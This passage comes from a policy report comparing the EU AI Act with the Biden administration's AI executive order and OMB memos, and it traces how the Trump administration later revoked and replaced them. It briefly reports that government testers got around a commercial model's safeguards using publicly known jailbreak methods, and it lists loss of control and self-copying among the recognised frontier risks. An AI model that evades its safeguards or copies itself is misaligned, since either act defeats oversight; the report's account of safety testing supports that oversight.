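A trade would have made sense, because the Parliament wanted binding model rules and strict limits on police, while the governments wanted police exemptions. The Parliament could have given way on facial recognition to overcome resistance to the model rules. People whose faces police scan would then have lost protections in exchange for rules on frontier developers, much as the third voter in Riker and Brams's example loses when the other two trade.

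The published accounts don't show that governments held out on AI models to win concessions on policing. Henning describes an early agreement on models followed by a separate fight over policing, and he reports no exchange between them. That order is some evidence against a trade, because governments seeking one would have had good reason to leave models until last. It isn't conclusive, since negotiators can reopen any point until they have agreed on everything.

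Support for the Council's demands within the Parliament better explains the pressure on it to compromise on policing. Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reports, writes that Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Parliament's Social Democrats, supported the demands at least temporarily. Her party governed Spain, which had an obvious interest in announcing a deal before its term chairing the Council ended. Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal and the Parliament's other lead negotiator, also supported the demands for a time. Benifei opposed them, and the Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

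Neither Benifei's public comments nor the campaigners' complaints point to a swap. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quotes him saying the long talks were "worth it". Access Now objected to the exceptions themselves, arguing that a ban with three exceptions is really a guide to using the technology. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, told Henning that governments had supported some of "the most foolish systems" imaginable. Campaigners had good reason to expose such a swap if they knew of one, but they did not take part in the negotiations.

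The concessions within each subject are easier to document. On policing, the Parliament accepted live identification and obtained tighter conditions and other bans. It also won the fundamental-rights impact assessment, according to *A GDPR for AI*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP. On models, France, Germany and Italy accepted binding duties and kept a role for a code. Negotiators may have privately traded concessions between the two subjects, but the known evidence can be explained without such a trade.

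Being part of a larger law probably helped the model rules pass. Governments wanted to finish the AI Act, and the Parliament could refuse a deal that had no chapter on models. A stand-alone bill would have given France, Germany and Italy less reason to compromise, though this is an inference, since no such bill existed. The civil-rights provisions had wide support before anyone proposed the model chapter, and there is little sign that they needed that chapter to pass.

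### What the adopted law contains

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later.

| Part of the Act | Who has to comply | Enforcer | Original start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Companies and public bodies that sell or use the banned systems | National authorities | 2 February 2025 |
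| General-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) | Developers of the models | The Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Suppliers and users of the systems | Mainly national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private users | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
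| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | Mainly manufacturers | National authorities | 2 August 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, later postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans eight practices, compared with four in the proposal:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm
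- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in such ways
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data
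- live biometric identification by police in public, outside the permitted purposes

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits EU advisory bodies and groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now with an important role in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations. None of the Act's bans concerns weapons or loss of control. For the most capable models, the Act relies on testing and safeguards, although the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

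Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Most of the list concerns decisions about individuals. Critical infrastructure is the clearest exception, because a failure in software that controls a water supply could cause large-scale harm without discriminating against anyone. Such software may not involve a frontier model either.

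Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, and design each system so that a person can override it. Before selling a system, they have to assess whether it complies. Organisations that use a system have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, and stop using it if they see a serious risk.

Article 27 also requires some users to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and life and health insurers that use AI to set prices. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then send the results to a national authority. But Article 27 does not stop them from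 using the system if the assessment finds a risk, and it does not cover most private employers.

The frontier-risk provisions apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which partly makes up for compute being only a proxy for ability.

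The European Commission can also change the threshold. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes compute as one of several ways to approximate what a model can do, and recommends adjusting the threshold as technology changes. A recital is an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose but creates no duties. By 2026, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as under review.

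*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four extra duties for developers of models in this category. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing similar to the red-teaming in Biden's order. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Biden's order required developers only to provide information, while Article 55 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

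### Fundamental rights inside the definition of systemic risk

Up to this point the Act could pass for two laws in one cover. Gil Gasiola notes that it classifies models independently of systems. What joins the two agendas is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
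3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on and use the models.

Help with biological weapons easily fits the definition, but discrimination is harder to place. If a model gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and hundreds of companies build hiring tools on it, the bias harms a fundamental right and spreads through every tool, so it fits the second and third parts of the definition.

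It is unclear whether bias is a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that it isn't, because a small model can have the same bias. A civil-rights group could reply that companies trust advanced models with decisions they would never have given to a weaker one, which makes the scale of the harm specific to advanced models. Both readings are reasonable. But if ordinary bias never counted, it would be hard to explain why legislators included fundamental rights in the definition, unless they meant only rarer harms, such as mass surveillance.

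Recital 110 supports the civil-rights group. Its list of risks includes "harmful bias and discrimination" and harm to privacy, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and models that copy themselves. Much of the wording comes from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments, including France, Germany and Italy, adopted in October 2023. But courts use recitals only to interpret a law's articles, so Recital 110 can't remove the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

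The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) includes harmful discrimination among its examples of systemic risk, but another version of the same questions and answers lists weapons and loss of control and omits discrimination. Later, the experts who drafted the Code of Practice had to decide which risks every developer must assess, and this became one of their main disputes.

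The duty to report serious incidents is a less noticed link between the Act's civil-rights and frontier-risk rules. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths, major disruption to infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a hiring tool broke discrimination law because of the model underneath it, the model's developer might have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had treated bias as a systemic risk beforehand. The definition refers to incidents involving AI systems, so applying it to a model takes some interpretation.

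### One model used for hiring

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb introduced earlier, training takes about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission and carry out the four duties in Article 55. Like any developer of a general-purpose model, it must also keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

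The same model is well below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have needed to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, compared with about 4.2 trillion for the EU threshold. Under the order's interim rule, the company would not have had to report this model to the US government.

Suppose a software company builds a tool on the model to rank job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives a nearly identical example, and treats the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings. It warns that such a tool could exclude women, men or disabled candidates. Software that only schedules interviews would be exempt.

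Most of the duties for the hiring tool fall on the software company, which the Act calls its provider. It has to test the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, tell customers how well it works for particular groups of people. It also has to run a quality management system, keep records for ten years, register the tool in an EU database and attach the CE mark. The model's developer has to give the software company the information it needs to meet these duties, under a written agreement.

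As the deployer, the supermarket has to assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it controls the input data, it has to make sure the data are relevant and representative. A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in the decision, and can still sue under existing discrimination law. A city council using the same tool would also have to assess its impact on fundamental rights, but the supermarket doesn't, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

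The supermarket could also skip the software company and have its recruiters paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The supermarket might then be responsible for testing, documentation and the CE mark, which few employers are equipped to handle. The chatbot's supplier would have to help unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

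No single company in this example has all the relevant information, so if the tool rejects too many women, investigators may need to get it from all three.

### Who enforces each part

National market surveillance authorities supervise the supermarket and the software company, and can demand documents, evaluate the tool and impose fines. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, under Article 88 as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, and it entrusts this work to its AI Office. For prohibited practices, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. For most other breaches, including those by model developers, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent.

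The division has exceptions. Under the 2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75*, the AI Office could also supervise the hiring tool if the model's developer sold it. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such systems. A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to provide what it considers relevant, under the European Commission's *Article 75*. An inspector looking into hiring bias can therefore use powers that legislators gave the AI Office over frontier developers, which is a practical example of the case for shared expertise.

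Enforcement of the Act depends on member states having inspectors. Member states had to designate their authorities and a national contact point by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

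## Carrying out the US order in 2024

Many deadlines in Biden's order fell in 2024, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were still two years away. The order set more than 100 requirements, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Separate offices carried out the order's two halves. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote rules for the government's own use of AI, and the Commerce Department dealt with the developers of frontier models.

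### Which government systems the guidance covered

Congress told OMB in a 2020 law to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. Three years later, GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) noted that there was still no government-wide guidance on how agencies should buy and use it. Biden's order then seems to have prompted OMB to issue the guidance within five months. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order, received 208 public comments, and issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the day it was due.

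OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classed an AI system as rights-impacting if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights or privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as housing and jobs, or access to essential services. It classed a system as safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or valuable or classified assets.

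An appendix listed 14 groups of uses that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting, including facial recognition and crime forecasting by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, tenant screening, hiring, and recommendations about child custody. OMB presumed another 14 groups to be safety-impacting, such as controlling dams or nuclear reactors, moving vehicles and robots, and handling dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Medical diagnosis and treatment appeared on both lists.

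The memorandum went further on police AI than the order, which had asked for little more than a report and had been criticised by campaigners. It also covered independent regulators, which the order had only encouraged to act, because OMB relied on the broader definition of "agency" in two AI statutes.

But M-24-10 exempted national security systems, and its safeguards did not apply to intelligence agencies. Some commenters feared that agencies would use the national security label to shield police or immigration systems. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the order required the exemption and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

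Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could decide that a listed use didn't meet the relevant definition. An officer who did so had to document a risk assessment, tell OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. This left some room for evasion, because the lists covered AI that would "significantly influence" a decision, while the definition of rights-impacting AI required the AI's output to be a principal basis for the decision. An officer could therefore exempt a listed tool by arguing that staff gave its output only modest weight.

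"Safety" in this memorandum concerned physical and similar harm from AI systems that agencies themselves used. A small AI program that controlled a dam's floodgates was safety-impacting, while a frontier model that an agency used to draft emails was not, even if it could have helped someone design a pathogen. The memorandum set no training-compute threshold, and OMB specified that no system was too simple to count. It also excluded agencies' work on general testing methods, such as ways to red-team AI models.

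M-24-10 came closest to addressing frontier risk in a recommendation on purchasing. OMB encouraged agencies that bought generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, to ask for adequate safeguards and red-teaming results. The memo combined civil rights with ordinary physical safety and left nearly all of the frontier agenda to Commerce.

### The minimum practices

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the practices below or stop using the AI.

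| When | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Additional practices for rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Write an impact assessment; test the AI in realistic conditions; have people outside the development team review the results | Look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones; consult affected communities |
| During use | Monitor performance; review the risks at least once a year; deal with new risks; train operators; require human oversight where decisions could seriously affect people; publish a plain-language description | Monitor for discrimination; tell people about adverse decisions; give them a human review if they appeal; let them opt out in favour of a person |

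In the impact assessment, agencies had to state the AI's purpose and expected benefit, with measurements where possible, along with its risks and the quality of its data. They were supposed to drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Several of the rights practices had qualifications. For example, agencies had to offer human review and a way to opt out only "where practicable".

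An agency that couldn't comply in time could ask OMB to extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain the delay and describe its interim precautions. OMB would not renew extensions.

Waivers were potentially more permissive because an agency's own Chief AI Officer could grant them without OMB's approval. The officer had to find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Waivers had no fixed end date, but after commenters complained that Chief AI Officers had too much discretion, OMB required the officers to recertify each waiver annually and publish a summary of the reasons.

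One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI. In response, OMB cited the two AI statutes and its long-standing authority over government information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to withhold budget approval from agencies that broke the rules, but it declined to commit to that. The memorandum also gave the public no enforceable rights, so compliance depended largely on how hard OMB pressed agencies.

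### An algorithm that flags benefit fraud

An agency that used AI to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims had to follow the full set of practices unless its Chief AI Officer decided otherwise, because M-24-10 listed detecting fraud against government services as a rights-impacting use. The Veterans Benefits Administration had a related tool for spotting fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details.

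The agency first writes its impact assessment, which might compare the money the tool is likely to save with the hardship caused by wrongly stopping payments. It then tests the tool on claims that investigators have already resolved. If the tool wrongly flags 800 of 40,000 honest claimants from one ethnic group and 600 of 10,000 from another, the error rates are 2 percent and 6 percent, so honest people in the smaller group are three times as likely to be flagged.

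M-24-10 set no numerical limit for such differences, but a threefold gap would be hard to dismiss. The agency might find that the tool treats frequent changes of address as suspicious and that people in the smaller group move more often. It could remove that factor and repeat the test. If the agency still couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool to make decisions. This duty was stronger than the one in Article 27 of the AI Act, which lets a public body go ahead after its assessment finds a risk.

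An office that had not helped build the tool would review the assessment and test results. The agency would not have to consult the people it was investigating, but it was supposed to consider consulting academics or civil society groups.

If the agency withheld a payment because of a flag, it would have to tell the claimant, give contact details and explain any right to appeal. It could delay the notice during an active criminal investigation. Where practicable, a person would reconsider the case on appeal. The claimant could not opt out of the screening, because OMB exempted tools used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

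### Contracts with AI suppliers

An agency that buys a fraud detector may not know how the supplier trained it. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, tried to solve this problem through contracts. OMB dated the memo 24 September 2024 and released it on 3 October. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), published that day, described the memo as a way to manage risks while promoting competition.

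Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 November and make them compliant by 1 December. Suppliers had to provide the information an agency needed to follow M-24-10, and either allow enough access for testing or regularly supply detailed results of their own tests. Where appropriate, contracts had to require results of tests for discrimination. Agencies were to test with their own data, which the supplier ideally could not see, and contracts couldn't forbid agencies to disclose the results. Suppliers also had to help with notices and appeals and, as far as practicable, report serious incidents within 72 hours or another period suited to their severity.

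M-24-18 required suppliers of general-purpose generative AI for agency-wide use to document training data, computing power and evaluations. These terms could have given agencies useful information about some frontier models. But they applied only to suppliers that wanted the government's business, and they did not require tests of whether a model could help with weapons.

For most other AI contracts, the memorandum applied only to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after its release and two months after Biden left office.

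OMB also asked the council of Chief AI Officers to collect examples of successful and failed purchases. A later GAO audit, reported by FedScoop, examined 44 AI contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and found that the selected agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. Most of that period preceded M-24-18, so the audit is weak evidence about whether the memorandum would have worked.

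### The AI Safety Institute

In London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST, its standards agency, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the March 2024 budget law but did not pass a bill that year to give it a permanent legal basis.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The companies joined voluntarily, and the institute had no power to block a release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December respectively.

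The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not discrimination. The institute also tried publicly known methods of getting around Claude's safeguards, most of which worked. The July 2023 company commitments had not guaranteed independent evidence of this kind.

NIST's other work connected the two agendas more closely. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a voluntary guide, lists 12 risks, including both harmful bias and help with chemical and biological weapons. M-24-18 suggested that agencies consult the profile when identifying risks in AI they planned to buy. The memo also told agencies to have facial recognition suppliers submit their systems to NIST for testing where practicable. A civil-rights rule could therefore use testing by the same agency that housed the frontier testers, although NIST had tested facial recognition long before Biden's order.

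The institute's guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models were less far along. It published a draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but had not finalized the guidelines when Biden left office.

### Commerce's reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The order's deadline for requiring reports from frontier developers was two days later. The survey collected information only once, and on 11 September the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

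The proposal kept the order's main thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of activity above either threshold, including anything planned for the next six months. For example, a company that expected to start a large training run in August 2025 would have had to report it by 15 April. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau would have used a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold.

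The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, a small burden for a company that can afford such models.

The bureau justified the rule almost entirely on national defence grounds. It argued that weapons manufacturers would need reliable models, that enemies might sabotage those models, and that the government had to prepare for hostile use of AI. This reasoning supports the legal explanation for why the order's reporting duty left out bias. The proposal did keep the order's definition of red-teaming, which covers discriminatory outputs, so the bureau might have received some evidence of bias. However, it would have kept company responses confidential.

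In a note to clients, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen predicted a final rule within months and warned that companies that didn't comply could face civil and criminal penalties. Commerce never finalized the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the order behind the rule when he took office on 20 January 2025.

### How much was working by January 2025

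Agencies' inventories of their AI uses provide the best evidence on how they carried out the order's civil-rights protections. By December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses and classed 227 of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Burgan reports in *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* that 206 of the 227 (91 percent) had received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, dealing with new risks and impact assessments.

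Martorana (2025), writing as the federal chief information officer, gave a more favourable account in *AI in Action*. She reported that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, and that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. She wrote that OMB had granted extensions in "select cases", a phrase that does not fit 206 out of 227. Her figures can still be consistent with Burgan's, because a system that had completed most of the practices could need an extension for just one.

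Both accounts almost certainly leave out the Justice Department. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses by 23 January 2025, an increase of 124, exactly the number Justice reported. The compliance figures are therefore of little use for judging federal policing.

Agencies also seem to have classified their systems differently. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 145 of the original 227 uses, most of them medical, while the health department classed only 4 of its 271 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains some of the difference. It had also written an internal guide that classified typical uses and gave reasons, so it may have reviewed its systems more thoroughly.

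The workload was also growing. Reported AI uses at 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Under M-24-10, agencies were to cover the costs of implementing the memo from existing resources or request more through the normal budget process.

GAO found in a September 2024 audit that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements it selected, which covered steps due by March 2024 such as setting up councils, issuing guidance and planning recruitment. GAO checked that OMB had issued M-24-10, but not whether agencies followed the memo's minimum practices. It also did not examine the frontier-risk provisions.

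| Measure | Position on 20 January 2025 | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10's minimum practices | In force, with extensions for most uses in the December count | Federal agencies |
| M-24-18's contract rules | In force for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| Commerce's survey | Issued in January 2024 | Companies identified as frontier developers |
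| Commerce's quarterly reporting rule | Proposed only | Nobody |
| AI Safety Institute's model tests | Results published for two models | Nobody; OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered |
| AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines | Second draft | Nobody |

The civil-rights half had produced more binding rules, though these applied only to the government and its suppliers. Legal procedure explains this better than a lack of attention to the frontier half, which had a new institute with its own money while the civil-rights half did not. OMB could instruct agencies by memorandum, while Commerce chose to set permanent duties for companies through a formal rule, which required a proposal and public comments. Commerce still took more than ten months to publish a proposal that closely followed the order's text. If it had started sooner, it might have left a final rule in place, which normally takes another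 round of notice and comment to repeal.

There is little sign that either half delayed the other, since mostly different offices did the work. The two halves also had different legal foundations. The AI statutes behind M-24-10 required OMB to have guidance and update it periodically, so a new administration couldn't cancel the memorandum without replacing it. OMB issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. By contrast, no statute required Commerce to finish its reporting rule.

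## The revocation of January 2025 and what survived

About a month after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Donald Trump promised to cancel it at a presidential campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) covered the rally on 2 December 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he accused the Secretary of Homeland Security of using AI to censor political speech and promised to ban such censorship on his first day in office.

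Trump's first public objection to Biden's order was about censorship, not biased hiring software or biological weapons. The order had little to do with censorship. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024) pointed out that it didn't deal with social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

### The campaign against the order

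On 8 July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order. The party objected that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The second objection probably refers to the civil-rights provisions, but the first could apply to those or to the frontier-risk rules. Defense One reported that the party gave no further explanation.

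Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, made a more detailed case in a letter of 1 July to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He objected that Congress had never enacted the reporting duties for large models and computing clusters, and he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing algorithms.

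In the letter, Cruz also attacked outside funding of government staff. He complained that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had paid for associates to work in a White House office that dealt with algorithmic discrimination. He made the same complaint about Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who supports effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Cruz saw civil-rights advocates and safety researchers, who often distrust each other, as part of one effort by large technology companies to write their own rules.

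He made the connection again at a committee meeting on 31 July. His opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, mocked companies for welcoming a bureaucracy that would protect people from bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the officials meant to regulate it.

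In November 2024 Cruz asked the Attorney General whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Centre was about to co-host a conference on safety frameworks for frontier models. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the Centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because its website mentioned unemployment and inequality. He also claimed that advocates of AI "safety" define AI's risks as disinformation, bias and environmental damage. One report he cited in support, an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

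This letter is some of the best evidence that combining the agendas hurt the frontier-risk agenda. Cruz attacked a group that worked mainly on frontier risk by associating it with social policy, and he cited NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lists both kinds of risk, as an example of censorship. But he might have made the association even if the agendas had been separate. He continued after the revocation, by then as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes his questions to the Future of Privacy Forum about grants for the "equitable use of AI" and about its membership of the AI Safety Institute's consortium.

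Other Republicans separated the two subjects. At the July 2024 meeting, the committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. MeriTalk reported that the bill passed on a voice vote and had sponsors including the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. Cruz called the institute "radical". Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that he had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire bill.

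The committee accepted one Cruz amendment on diversity. The amendment, quoted in Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*, would have required the president to prohibit federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess its unequal effects on different groups. The committee thus supported frontier testing and opposed part of the civil-rights agenda in the same bill. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) warned that the approaching elections left little time for a full Senate vote, and the bill never became law.

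Public support similarly varied by subject. Defense One cited an Ipsos poll from late 2023 in which more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests for AI safety. Republicans were less enthusiastic about the order's policies on AI in criminal justice and health care.

### The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office. Executive Order 14148, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. In the statement of purpose, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but he didn't mention AI. To carry out the revocations, he told agency heads to end the implementation of "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity,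 equity and inclusion). That instruction makes little sense for a rule about reporting large training runs.

The list of revoked actions was too broad to reveal a specific objection to the AI order. It includes 67 of the 162 executive orders that Biden issued (41 percent), among them orders on COVID-19, clean cars and the line of succession at the Department of Agriculture.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" US policy and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His advisers had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI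 action plan.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that revoking Biden's order did not undo the actions agencies had taken under it, so the review was necessary. What happened to each action depended on its legal basis.

| Provision of Biden's order | What happened after the revocation |
|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers and owners of computing clusters | The duty ended; Commerce had only proposed a permanent rule |
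| AI Safety Institute | Commerce gave it a new name and mission in June 2025 |
| Rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies | Commerce had only proposed them; part of the proposal also relied on a Trump order of January 2021, which remained |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025 |
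| AI purchasing rules | OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 on the same day |
| Hiring guidance for federal contractors | Trump revoked the 1965 order on discrimination by contractors, on which the guidance relied, on 21 January 2025 |
| Protection from biased AI in health programmes | The revocation left the health department's final rule of 2024 in place |

Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures said in a 2024 Defense One article that agencies would have to go through formal rulemaking to cancel any final rules. This protected the health department's rule, which was final, but not Commerce's reporting rule, which was unfinished. The revocation also left in place a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Biden's order had used for its cloud provisions, as Trump told Congress in a March letter.

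### What OMB kept and dropped

OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. The memorandum replaces the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single category, high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, privacy, access to services, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

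| Practice in M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Test the AI in realistic conditions | Kept |
| Write an impact assessment | Kept, with a cost analysis and the signature of an official who accepts the risk |
| Have people outside the development team review it | Kept |
| Monitor performance and deal with new risks | Kept, but without a fixed yearly review |
| Train operators and provide human oversight | Kept |
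| Compare performance between demographic groups and reduce harmful differences | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers civil rights and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Monitor for discrimination | Agencies monitor for harmful effects, including possible breaches of civil-rights law |
| Consult affected communities | Agencies let users and the public send feedback "where appropriate" |
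| Publish a plain-language description | Dropped as a separate practice; yearly public inventories continue |
| Tell people about adverse decisions | Dropped |
| Offer human review if people appeal | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Let people opt out | Dropped, except in pilot projects where possible |

General safeguards survived better than those written specifically for civil rights. People affected by a decision can still appeal, but unless another law requires notice, the agency no longer has to tell them that AI contributed to the decision. People who don't know AI was used may not think to challenge it.

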